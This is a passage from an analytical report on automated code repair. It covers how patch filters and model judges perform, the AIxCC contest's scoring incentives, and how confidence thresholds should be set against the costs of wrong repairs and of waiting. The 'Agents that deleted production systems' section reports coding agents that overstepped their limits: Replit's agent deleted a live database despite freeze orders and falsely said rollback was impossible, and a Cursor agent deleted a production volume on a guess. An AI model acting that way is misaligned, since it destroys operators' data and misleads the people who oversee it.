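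Mathews and Nagappan then combined the plain model's ticket filter with the agent's patch filter. Of 642 patches, 333 remained, and 142 of those were wrong. The share of wrong patches fell from 63% to 43%, but the filters also removed 46 of the 237 correct patches, or 19%. The test slightly favours the ticket filter because the researchers paired vague tickets only with wrong patches, so rejecting a vague ticket could never discard a correct patch.

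The gain was smaller for agents whose patches were more often correct before filtering. The share of correct patches rose from 51% to 61% for Amazon Q and from 56% to 64% for SWE-agent. OpenHands gained about as much as Amazon Q, but the filter rejected 30% of its correct patches, compared with 11% of Amazon Q's. OpenHands' patches were about 30 times as long on average, and the filter was more likely to reject long patches whether or not they were correct.

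*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta agent that fixes failing tests in the company's own code. A language model judges each patch that passes the tests, using a prompt with ten examples of patches that engineers would accept and ten that they wouldn't. On 244 patches graded by engineers, the model rejected 72 of 187 unacceptable ones and 11 of 57 acceptable ones. Its rejections were right 87% of the time, but rejecting patches at random would have been right 77% of the time. (The paper's results table lists the 87% beside the wrong class.) Among the patches the model accepted, 29% were acceptable, compared with 23% before the filter.

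A judge's verdict can be weighed like a test result, by how far a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct.

| Judge | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with a specification | 76% | 42% | 1.8 |
| o4-mini on BouncerBench | 87% | 54% | 1.6 |
| Codex on BouncerBench | 83% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 81% | 62% | 1.3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Google and Meta had already removed patches that failed tests, which leaves the harder cases, while BouncerBench includes patches that break existing tests. Meta's engineers could also reject a working patch for its style. Still, all four judges provide much weaker evidence than a good set of tests. By the earlier rough estimate, passing SWE-bench's tests multiplies the odds by about seven.

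Over three months in 2025, Meta's agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed about 80% of them and accepted 405, or 25.5% of the total. Maddila and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge and the other checks work, but they didn't publish a comparable set of patches without the judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown. A filter that counts every incomplete patch as a failure would also withhold some that help engineers. In 19 of 100 sampled comments, engineers described a partly correct patch as useful, for example because it pointed to the right file.

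### Declining when there is nothing to fix

Another 47 of the comments at Meta concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Maddila and colleagues responded with simple rules, so the system now checks that the test fails reliably before the agent starts, and it doesn't publish a patch if an engineer has already attached one to the task.

Newer models still need such rules. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after the real fix had already been applied. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, although agents could edit tests and documentation. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and others found that it was gone but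 edited the code anyway.

The instructions strongly affected how often agents correctly left the code alone. Given only the issue, GPT-5.4 mini did so 60.5% of the time. Asking it to reproduce the bug before changing anything lowered the rate to 47.5%, but also allowing it to stop if there was nothing to fix raised the rate to 88.5%. The prompt with both instructions raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 65% to 80.5%. Neither model became worse at fixing real bugs. More reasoning had no significant effect, so Gloaguen and colleagues blame the unnecessary changes on training, which mostly rewards producing a patch.

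The same prompt did harm when an earlier fix had failed. On 150 issues with a faulty patch already in place, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases with the plain issue text and 81% with permission to stop. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. The instruction made the agents more willing to decline without making them much better at telling a finished repair from a faulty one. If a test that reproduces the reported fault exists, an operator could catch many of these cases by running it instead of asking the agent whether the fault remains.

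Other evidence suggests that agents from 2026 remain poor judges of patches. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects, and concluded that agents asked to review "barely tell right from wrong". Later changes in a chain build on any mistake the agent misses.

Running the patched program can catch errors that other checks miss. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of agents on security repairs, checks that a patched program still behaves correctly on harmless inputs. Without this check, the share of tasks counted as solved would rise by 8.1 percentage points on average. The researchers read all 18 patches by Codex that failed only this check and found that none fixed the vulnerability. None of the model judges in the table above was that precise, though a live system often lacks a reference for correct behaviour.

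Google has since put more emphasis on tests. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, report that code owners strongly prefer a patch that comes with a test reproducing the bug. Google's agent had been writing only the fix, and the version of a patch that appeared most often was selected. Tests vary more than fixes do, so patches with tests split into small groups and were not selected.

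Cheng and colleagues had the agent write both a fix and a test, and changed the selection rule to compare only the fixes. On 120 bugs, the share of selected patches with both a working fix and a working test rose from 8% to 16%, while the share with a working fix stayed at about 30%. Reviewers therefore get better evidence about a patch, but the patch is no more likely to be right. The experiment left out the abstention filter, so the live system may do better.

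### What a 53% success rate would mean without a reviewer

All of these gains are for patches that a person will read. A 53% success rate is good for that purpose, because in the running example showing a patch is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 25%. The filters move Google's system from well below that threshold to well above it.

Releasing the same patches unreviewed would be a mistake in almost any service. With a 53% chance of success and a $150 review, release is cheaper only if a wrong repair costs less than $150 ÷ 0.47, or about $320. If a wrong repair costs $1,500, releasing all 12 patches loses about $8,500 on average, while a perfect reviewer could check them for $1,800. During an outage, release would be the better choice only if waiting for the reviewer cost more than about $1,050 in failed refunds. For null pointer bugs, where the success rate is 62%, release is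 cheaper only if a wrong repair costs less than about $395.

More filtering of the same kind would not easily close the gap. Going from 53% to the 90% needed in the $1,500 case means multiplying the odds by eight. A judge as good as Codex is on BouncerBench would roughly double them, so the system would need three such judges, each making mistakes independently of the others and of Google's existing filters. Each would also reject about 17% of the correct patches that reached it.

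As a starting point for future work on costs, Cambronero and colleagues sketch a formula for the show decision. Let V be the value of fixing the bug, C the cost of leaving it unfixed, H the cost of a review and p the probability that the patch is correct. Showing the patch is worth pV − (1 − p)C − H, and withholding it is worth −C. Showing is therefore better when:

p > H/(V + C)

If V + C is $600 and H is $150, the formula gives the same 25% threshold. It omits the harm from a wrong patch entering the code base, so it can't be used to set a threshold for release.

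The decision to attempt a fix has the same form, with the cost of computing in place of H. If an attempt costs $5, it is worth making when its chance of success is above about 0.8%, as long as a bad patch can still be stopped before it reaches a reviewer. On those figures, a system that declines 135 of 174 bugs declines far too many. It could attempt nearly all of them, then use the abstention score and the patch score together to decide which patches to show reviewers. A very strong patch could then reach a reviewer even if the bug report had looked unpromising.

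## What did repair systems do when wrong patches cost them points?

With filters like Google's, the operator decides how bad a wrong patch is. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, the rules set the penalty. Seven repair systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges based on real open-source C and Java projects. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the code, and each system had to find and patch as many as it could. Wrong patches lowered a system's score, but usually by so little that even a patch that was very likely wrong was worth submitting.

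### How the scoring worked

A system could earn up to 2 points for proving that a fault existed with an input that crashed the program, and up to 6 for a patch. Judging whether a bug report was accurate earned up to 1 point. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a correct patch earned 3 to 6 points. A system could also earn points by linking a patch to the crash it fixed, but it lost points if the link was wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest, that the point values reflect how much developer time each submission saves or wastes.

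The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy multiplier, which the official scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) defines as:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At 50% accuracy, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, so the system loses 6% of its points. At 40% it loses 13%, and at 90% it loses almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues give the same reductions. The text version of *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* by Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), the fourth-placed team, gives the formula as 1 − (1 − r)/4, but that would mean losing 12.5% at 50% accuracy and 15% at 40%.

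A patch counted as inaccurate if it didn't build, didn't fix any known fault, or was a duplicate. To fix a fault, it had to stop every crash input that any team or the organisers had found for that fault. One team's crash inputs could therefore invalidate a rival's patch and lower the rival's accuracy, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by the second-placed team. A patch that built but failed the functional tests earned nothing but didn't affect accuracy, because the organisers considered it normal for developers to revise a patch after a failed test.

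### When a doubtful patch was worth submitting

Suppose a system has submitted a crash input and a correct patch on a challenge, worth 8 points together, and has a patch for a second fault. Ignoring time decay and duplicates, the total rises to 14 if the new patch is right. If it is wrong, r falls to 2/3 and the multiplier to 80/81, so the system loses about 0.10 points. With p as the probability that the patch is right, the system breaks even when:

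6p = 0.10 × (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 1.6%, so the system should submit any patch with a better chance than that. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Submissions so far | Score now | If the next patch is right | If it is wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crash input | 2.00 | 8.00 | 1.88 | 2.0% |
| One crash input, one correct patch | 8.00 | 14.00 | 7.90 | 1.6% |
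| One correct patch | 6.00 | 12.00 | 5.63 | 5.9% |
| One correct patch, one wrong | 5.63 | 11.85 | 4.81 | 11.5% |
| One correct patch, three wrong | 4.10 | 10.44 | 3.54 | 8.1% |

The break-even probability rises to about 12% after one wrong patch and then falls, because a system that has made several mistakes has fewer points left to lose. A system with no points on a challenge loses nothing by guessing, unless it later earns points on that challenge.

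Two other rules raise these figures. Near the deadline, when a correct patch earns only 3 points, the 1.6% rises to about 3% and the 11.5% to about 20%. Linking a patch to a crash adds 4 points if the patch works. If the patch doesn't stop that crash, the system loses a point and has two inaccurate submissions instead of one. For a system with only a crash input, submitting both the patch and the link raises the break-even probability from 2% to about 11%.

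In *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) say that any false submissions "significantly degrade the overall score". In the 8-point example, one wrong patch lowers the score by about 1%. The claim is closer to the truth for a system that is often wrong. If a system has submitted one correct patch and one wrong one, a second wrong patch lowers its score by 14%. Even that penalty is far too small to require high confidence. If a correct patch earns 6 points, a wrong one would have to lose 54 to make a 90% threshold worthwhile.

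### How the teams limited wrong patches

Three systems, from the teams Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, could submit patches for suspected faults that they hadn't reproduced with a crash input. All three delayed these patches. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if enough of its patches for reproduced faults had succeeded. Fuzzing Brain's system waited until half the time had passed without a crash input and submitted at most three such patches per challenge. Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

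Waiting reduced the points a correct patch could earn. On a challenge with a six-hour deadline, a correct patch would earn at most 5.6 points after Theori's delay, 4.5 after Fuzzing Brain's and about 3.3 after Lacrosse's. In the 8-point example, even if waiting until the halfway point let the system catch every wrong patch, it would still do better to submit at once if the patch had more than about a 6% chance of being right.

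The teams had another reason to wait. A system that reproduces the fault later has more evidence and can write a better patch. Submitting that patch would turn an earlier correct guess into a duplicate, which counted as inaccurate, because the contest scored the last working patch for each fault.

The other four teams' systems patched only faults they had reproduced. Kim and colleagues say that Team Atlanta, the winner, did this to make its patches precise enough, although the rules allowed patches without a crash input.

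Every system checked that a patch built and stopped a known crash, and all but 42-b3yond-6ug's ran the project's tests. Team Atlanta and Shellphish also used a language model to judge patches. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and held its patches for at least an hour before submitting them, starting with those that stopped the most crashes. Fuzzing Brain used a language model to judge patches and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds, but only for faults it hadn't reproduced.

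These rules used delays, caps and extra checks instead of comparing a patch's estimated chance of success with the break-even probability. Theori's success requirement came closest to that comparison, since a record of past patches gives a rough base rate. However, that record covered reproduced faults, for which the system had more evidence.

### What the teams' patches earned

DARPA reports that the systems together patched 43 of the planted vulnerabilities. The table covers the five teams with the most patch points. The counts are calculated from the accuracy and points reported by Zhang and colleagues and, for Fuzzing Brain, from the 14 patched vulnerabilities reported by Sheng and colleagues. The last column includes penalties for every kind of submission.

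| Team | Patch accuracy | Correct patches | Inaccurate patches | Patch points | Points lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 31 | 6 | 171.0 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 19 | 5 | 100.9 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 31.7% | about 20 | just over 40 | 101.6 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 14 | 46 | 68.8 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 100% | at least 10 | 0 | 54.3 | 0.1 |

Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted nearly 90% of these teams' inaccurate patches. Zhang and colleagues found that the inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that parallel runs submitted patches without enough checks for duplicates. Both teams also allowed patches for faults they had not reproduced, but that may not be the main cause.

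The bursts had a limited effect on scores because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately. Only 44% of Theori's submissions of all kinds were accurate, but the multiplier reduced its score by 7%, or 16.3 points. That loss still kept it out of second place, since it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

Fuzzing Brain had 46 inaccurate patches and Shellphish had none, but Fuzzing Brain earned more patch points. Caution may not explain Shellphish's lower score, because Shellphish also reported several technical problems, including a misconfigured budget for its language models.

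The bug reports show more directly how the scoring favoured answering over abstaining. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight of them accurate. Fuzzing Brain's system judged only seven, got all of them right and earned 6.2 points. 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged all 13, got three wrong and earned 9.7.

Outside the contest, Zhang and colleagues also ran two agents on the planted vulnerabilities: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and one of Team Atlanta's own patching agents. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. In the contest, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. The lower rates suggest that the complete systems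 were better at producing or selecting patches, though the two sets of patches didn't cover the same mix of faults.

### What the results mean for production

The contest is a better guide to when a system should show a patch to developers than to when it should release one, because its weights represent developers' time and a wrong patch could not break a live service. The penalty was light even as a model of review. If a correct patch saves $600, a break-even probability of 1.6% implies that a review costs only about $10, and 11.5% implies about $70.

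At the earlier figure of $150 per review, checking Fuzzing Brain's 60 patches would cost $9,000 and save only $8,400, although duplicates might take less time to check. Releasing them without review would be far worse if each wrong patch cost $1,500. Even Team Atlanta's accuracy of 84% is below the 0.90 release threshold at that cost.

Withholding every patch for an unreproduced fault would also block some patches for real vulnerabilities. The systems found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, as well as the planted ones. Slides from AIxCC's results presentation list 11 patches for the unplanted vulnerabilities, three of them without a crash input. In production, an operator could send such patches to a reviewer with a note that the system hadn't reproduced the fault.

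As a test of incentives, the contest lacks a comparison group. All seven teams faced the same penalty, so the results can't show how much more they would have withheld if wrong patches had cost 54 points. Nor can they show which precautions worked. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several crash inputs, fuzz them or have a model review them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test these methods separately. (Their co-authors include contest organisers and members of three of the teams.)

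The final ranking is even weaker evidence of judgement, because technical failures explain most of the gaps between teams. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to Trail of Bits and Theori falling behind. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches.

The contest graded patches more thoroughly than most companies could, using crash inputs from seven teams and the organisers, followed by human review. But it covered only faults that an input could expose through a crash or similar failure, such as running out of time or memory. A payment service that silently skips a refund does not fail in this way, so a system could do well in the contest without being able to tell whether a patch for that fault was right.

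## What do wrong repairs cost, and what does waiting cost?

DARPA's organisers could set the penalty for a wrong patch in the rules, but a company with a live service has to estimate the harm from a wrong patch and from waiting for a person. Published accounts of failures are most useful for estimating the worst cases. The older accounts involve ordinary automation instead of language models, but the decision is the same, because the software restores a service without asking anyone.

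### Automation that made outages worse

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, keeps customers' data on virtual disks called volumes, with copies on several machines. When a machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats that machine as failed and looks for space to make a new copy. This normally takes milliseconds. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) reports that engineers upgrading a network sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. Many machines lost contact with each other, and when the network came back they all looked for space at once, used up what there was and kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the affected zone (a group of data centres) stopped working. The searching also triggered a rare bug that crashed more machines, whose volumes then needed new copies too.

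Each machine's diagnosis would have been reasonable on an ordinary day. But so many machines losing their partners at the same moment suggests a network fault, and no machine checked whether others had lost theirs too. Stopping the search didn't bring the volumes back because they still needed space, so staff had to move servers in from elsewhere in the region. AWS needed almost 11 hours to stop the spread and more than three and a half days to reach the last volumes. It never recovered 0.07% of the zone's volumes in a consistent state, and it gave customers in the zone ten days of free use. It also planned to make the machines search less often and try their old partners first.

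GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an automated repair that followed a correct diagnosis. Maintenance work cut off GitHub's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. A program called Orchestrator couldn't reach the main databases there, so it switched to copies on the West Coast. But GitHub's East Coast applications couldn't work properly with the delay of sending every database request across the country. The East Coast databases had also accepted a few seconds of changes that hadn't reached the West Coast, so switching back would have lost data. Engineers chose to protect the data and rebuild from backups, and the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub says it lost no user data, although staff had to reconcile some records by hand and about 200,000 queued notifications to other services expired.

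GitHub's databases really were unreachable, so greater confidence that they were would have changed nothing. Waiting a minute would have avoided the incident, which lasted about 2,000 times as long as the original fault. To prevent a repeat, GitHub stopped Orchestrator from moving main databases between regions.

Two automated errors contributed to an AWS outage in October 2025, and only one was a repair. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the first came from a program that routinely updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy of the program checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but was then delayed for so long that a second copy installed an even newer plan. The first copy then overwrote that plan with its older one. A clean-up job deleted the older plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses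 in the affected region. Repeating the check just before the change would probably have caught the problem. The software couldn't recover by itself, and engineers took 2 hours and 37 minutes to restore the addresses.

The second error came from a system that removes faulty equipment from service. Some new servers failed their health checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. The system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back when the next check passed. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Connection errors continued for about four hours, until engineers turned the failover off and the healthy equipment returned. The alternating results were good evidence that the diagnosis was unreliable. A higher threshold, such as requiring several failures in a row, might well have prevented the removals. AWS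 decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a device that spreads traffic among servers) can remove.

### Agents that deleted production systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says the agent did this after database queries returned nothing, so it may have been attempting a repair. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the order was only text in a prompt, and the agent still had access to the database.

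The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a loss of about 100 hours of work on a demonstration app. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

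The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was clearly an attempted repair. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It could have checked by looking up which environment used the volume.

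In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine that let it do anything in the account. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API the agent used did not, and the customer's backups disappeared from view along with the volume. Railway restored everything from separate off-site backups. This took 30 minutes once PocketOS's founder reached Railway's chief executive, so most of the delay probably came from finding someone who could reverse the deletion.

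Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletions through that interface were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour undo window for the interface. One of Railway's commands for deleting files no longer runs when an AI agent calls it.

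Amazon disputes the last case. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, in December 2025. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* cites sources who claim Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* describes the task as fixing a minor bug, which would make this a repair, but Techzine mentions only "certain changes".

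Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions in use) and says that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, affected one service in one region, and prompted no customer enquiries. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to an Amazon statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Both accounts are consistent with an agent that could make a destructive change without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

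| Incident | Was it a repair? | Could staff undo it? | Recovery time | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS storage, 2011 | Yes | Mostly, with extra servers | Over 3.5 days | A limit on simultaneous searches |
| GitHub databases, 2018 | Yes | Not without losing data | 24 hours | A short wait, or a ban on moves between regions |
| DynamoDB addresses, 2025 | No, a routine update | Yes, by hand | 2.6 hours | A second check just before the change |
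| AWS load balancers, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by turning failover off | About 4 hours | A higher threshold, or a limit on removals |
| Replit, 2025 | Possibly | Yes | Not reported | No access to live data |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | Only by the hosting company | 30 hours | A narrower token, or a working undo |
| Kiro, 2025 | Reports differ | Not reported | 13 hours, disputed | Narrower permissions |

Only the load balancers clearly needed a higher confidence threshold. At Replit and PocketOS, no separate program compared a confidence estimate with a threshold before the agent could delete anything. Such a check might not have helped if the estimate came from the agent, since the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave high ratings to most of their failed patches. An access token that can't delete live data protects that data however confident the agent is.

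### Estimating the loss from a wrong repair

These incidents are poor guides to the average loss, L, because most wrong repairs do far less damage. But leaving them out makes L too low. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong repairs cost $500 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $1,500, so if a review costs $150, the release threshold is 0.90. A team that has released 50 wrong repairs has a 60% chance of having seen none of the expensive kind, in which case it would estimate L at $500 and set its threshold at 0.70.

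A working undo also lowers L. If an hour of disruption costs $600, the 30 hours at PocketOS would cost $18,000, which would put the threshold at 0.99. A half-hour restore would cost $300, which would put it at 0.50.

Smaller harms are harder to see because people rarely write post-mortems about them. GitHub's availability report for October 2025 does describe a small incident, in which 0.038% of requests for large files failed. GitHub responded by improving its validation of a category of device repairs. An error rate that low would be easy to miss in a smaller service.

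Wrong patches take up reviewers' time even when nobody releases them. Meta's engineers accepted roughly one in three of the patches they reviewed, so if each review cost $150, each accepted patch would have cost about $470 in reviews.

A regression, in which a patch breaks something that used to work, costs more. If regressions occurred at the 7.8% rate that Wang and colleagues found on SWE-bench, and each cost $1,000 to find and fix, they would add an average of $78 to the cost of releasing a patch, about half the price of a review.

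A masked fault gets more expensive the longer it stays hidden. The refund crash is visible in the monitoring software, but a patch could stop the crash by skipping five $50 refunds a day. If nobody notices for six weeks, customers lose $10,500 while the repair counts as a success.

After a bad failure, an operator may also stop using the automation. After the October 2025 outage, AWS turned off the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records worldwide until it could fix the fault. Or suppose one bad release leads a team to review its next 100 patches, that it would otherwise have released without review. The reviews cost $15,000, ten times the $1,500 lost directly to the bad release, although some of that caution may be justified.

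Distrust can also stop a team from using automatic repair at all. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals by the analyst Bob Laliberte, in which 59.7% chose trust or the time needed to validate the technology as the biggest barrier to letting AI agents act autonomously. Still, 28.5% said they used AI for autonomous actions in networking, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys.

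### The cost of waiting during an outage

Waking someone is often a small part of the wait. In GitHub's 2018 outage, alerts went off within two minutes and several engineers soon responded. Ten minutes after the outage began, they saw that the databases were in the wrong arrangement, and after 21 minutes they called in database specialists. In October 2025, AWS engineers took 50 minutes to trace the failure to DynamoDB's addresses. Monitoring took 82 minutes to detect the load balancer problem, and engineers took another 2 hours and 44 minutes to turn off the failover. A small firm could easily be slower than these large companies, which have staff on call.

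The table applies waits like these to the earlier refund outage, with the same costs ($600 per hour, $150 per review and $1,500 per wrong release).

| Wait that acting would avoid | Cost of the wait | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $100 | 0.84 |
| 50 minutes | $500 | 0.68 |
| 2 hours 37 minutes | $1,570 | 0.44 |

An outage can raise the cost of a mistake as well as the cost of waiting, as GitHub's failover shows, but these thresholds account only for the higher cost of waiting. If a wrong repair caused 24 hours of failed refunds, it would cost about $14,500, and the threshold would be 0.96 even with a 50-minute wait.

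A system can shorten the wait for a human repair by diagnosing the fault before it calls anyone. An engineer who receives a proposed rollback and the evidence for it may need ten minutes instead of 50, which would raise the confidence threshold for acting alone from 0.68 to 0.84. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a similar proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Agents would respond first to every alert, fix what they could and page a person only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled". Hochstein points out that such an agent would itself be extremely complex control software, and he expects incidents to follow.

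The evidence may also support the wrong diagnosis. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, writes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is very good at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. This is a serious weakness during an outage, when many measurements go wrong together.

Waiting for people doesn't remove the risk of a wrong repair either. During a GitHub incident in October 2024 that lasted more than 19 hours, attempts to recover a database caused further failures. GitHub doesn't attribute those attempts to automation in its report. The earlier formula for deferring to a fallible person includes the cost of such mistakes.

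### Security flaws waiting for a patch

A known security flaw may do no harm for weeks and then let in an attacker. The expected cost of leaving it open is the daily chance of an attack times the loss from an attack times the number of days. With a 0.1% daily chance and a $300,000 loss, each day costs $300. Suppose a bad patch would cause a $15,000 outage and a review costs $150. The release threshold is 0.97 if a reviewer can look at the patch within a day, and 0.83 if the patch has to wait ten days. If attackers learn of the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1%, the threshold for a ten-day wait falls to 0.33.

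Long waits are becoming more likely because AI tools are finding flaws faster. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. A team that can review 170 patches a month would need more than eight months to review 1,400.

Releasing patches quickly can also do harm. In November 2026, more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users lost their email, and over the next six days outages hit the US air traffic regulator, Chase, United Airlines and others. Entrepreneur reports that a system upgrade had gone wrong in most cases, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of the failures to patches for flaws that AI had found. Forrester analysts put more weight on complexity, calling the outages "ordinary failures inside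 extraordinarily complex systems" in ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*. Entrepreneur rules out rogue AI as the cause and doesn't say that any automated system released the patches. The outages are therefore evidence of how much harm a bad patch can do, whether a person or an automated system approves it.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Companies rarely publish how many automatic repairs succeed, so it is hard to calculate how often they go wrong. AWS lists seven post-mortems from August 2019 to October 2025, about one a year. Over the same period, its machines continually replaced lost copies of data, mostly without anyone noticing.

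Two services could each have one disastrous failover in six years, and write identical post-mortems, but have very different failure rates. A service that performs ten failovers a year has had 60 in that time, so its failure rate is 1.7%. One that performs 1,000 a day has had about 2.2 million, so its failure rate is less than one in a million. If a wrong failover costs $150,000 and a review costs $150, the first service should defer to a person and the second should act.

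The 2011 AWS post-mortem includes a partial count of automation failures, which is rare. AWS reports that 2.5% of the region's databases with a copy in a second zone got stuck and failed to switch to that copy automatically. Most of these had hit a bug that meant an automatic switch would risk data loss, so people had to step in. The figure covers only failures to act, so it doesn't measure how often the automation acted wrongly.

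Counting successful repairs can overstate their benefit, because some faults clear up without help. If Orchestrator had restarted a server during GitHub's 43-second disconnection, the databases would have been reachable again moments later, and a simple log would have recorded a successful repair. To measure what the repairs achieve, an operator would have to delay some of them at random, where a short delay is safe, and count how many faults clear up anyway.

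## How should the threshold vary with the kind of risk?

A wrong repair to a test may waste half an hour of an engineer's time, while a wrong change to a database can destroy records for good. A single threshold would be too strict for the test or too lax for the database. A team can instead sort its repairs into risk classes by how much harm they could do, how easily they can be undone and how far their effects could spread, then set a threshold for each class.

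### What makes one repair riskier than another

The loss from a wrong repair, L, depends on how badly it harms each customer, how many customers it reaches, how long it runs before someone notices, and how much of the harm staff can reverse. For the patch that skips five $50 refunds a day, L is $250 if someone notices after one day. If a review costs $150, the release threshold is then 0.40. If no one notices for six weeks, L is $10,500 and the threshold rises to 0.986.

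The loss grows with the number of services a fault affects. If the faulty line is in a library that 20 services share, and each service loses as much, the total loss over six weeks is $210,000 and the threshold is 0.9993.

The company could pay the skipped refunds once it found them, leaving mainly the cost of staff time and some annoyed customers. It couldn't restore deleted card details without a backup. Reversing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. Railway's 48-hour undo window wouldn't help a customer who discovered a deletion on the third day.

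Urgency instead increases D, the loss from deferring. A team should judge urgency separately for each repair, since the same code can need an urgent repair one day and a routine one the next.

### Thresholds for five classes of repair

The table applies the basic formula, 1 − D/L, to five classes. It assumes that nothing is urgent and that reviewers catch every wrong repair. The dollar figures are invented, and L is an average over all the wrong repairs in a class. The last column shows how much evidence each threshold needs under the rule of three.

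| Class | Loss from a wrong repair (L) | Cost of deferring (D) | Threshold | Repairs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a test only | $300 | $60 | 0.80 | 15 |
| Null check in an internal tool | $1,500 | $150 | 0.90 | 30 |
| Authentication or payment code | $150,000 | $300 | 0.998 | 1,500 |
| Deletion or migration of data | $1,000,000 | $500 | 0.9995 | 6,000 |
| Software in a medical device | $20,000,000 | $2,000 | 0.9999 | 30,000 |

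D rises down the table because riskier changes need specialist reviewers and more testing. This partly offsets the rise in L. A wrong repair to the medical device costs 20 times as much as a wrong migration, but the review costs four times as much, so the tolerable failure rate is only five times lower.

The low threshold for tests is less safe than it looks, because a repair that loosens a test breaks nothing by itself but can let a later wrong patch through. If one in 20 wrong test repairs eventually lets through a fault that costs $15,000, L rises by $750, from $300 to $1,050, and the threshold rises to 0.94, which is stricter than the threshold for the internal tool.

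### Too few repairs to check the highest thresholds

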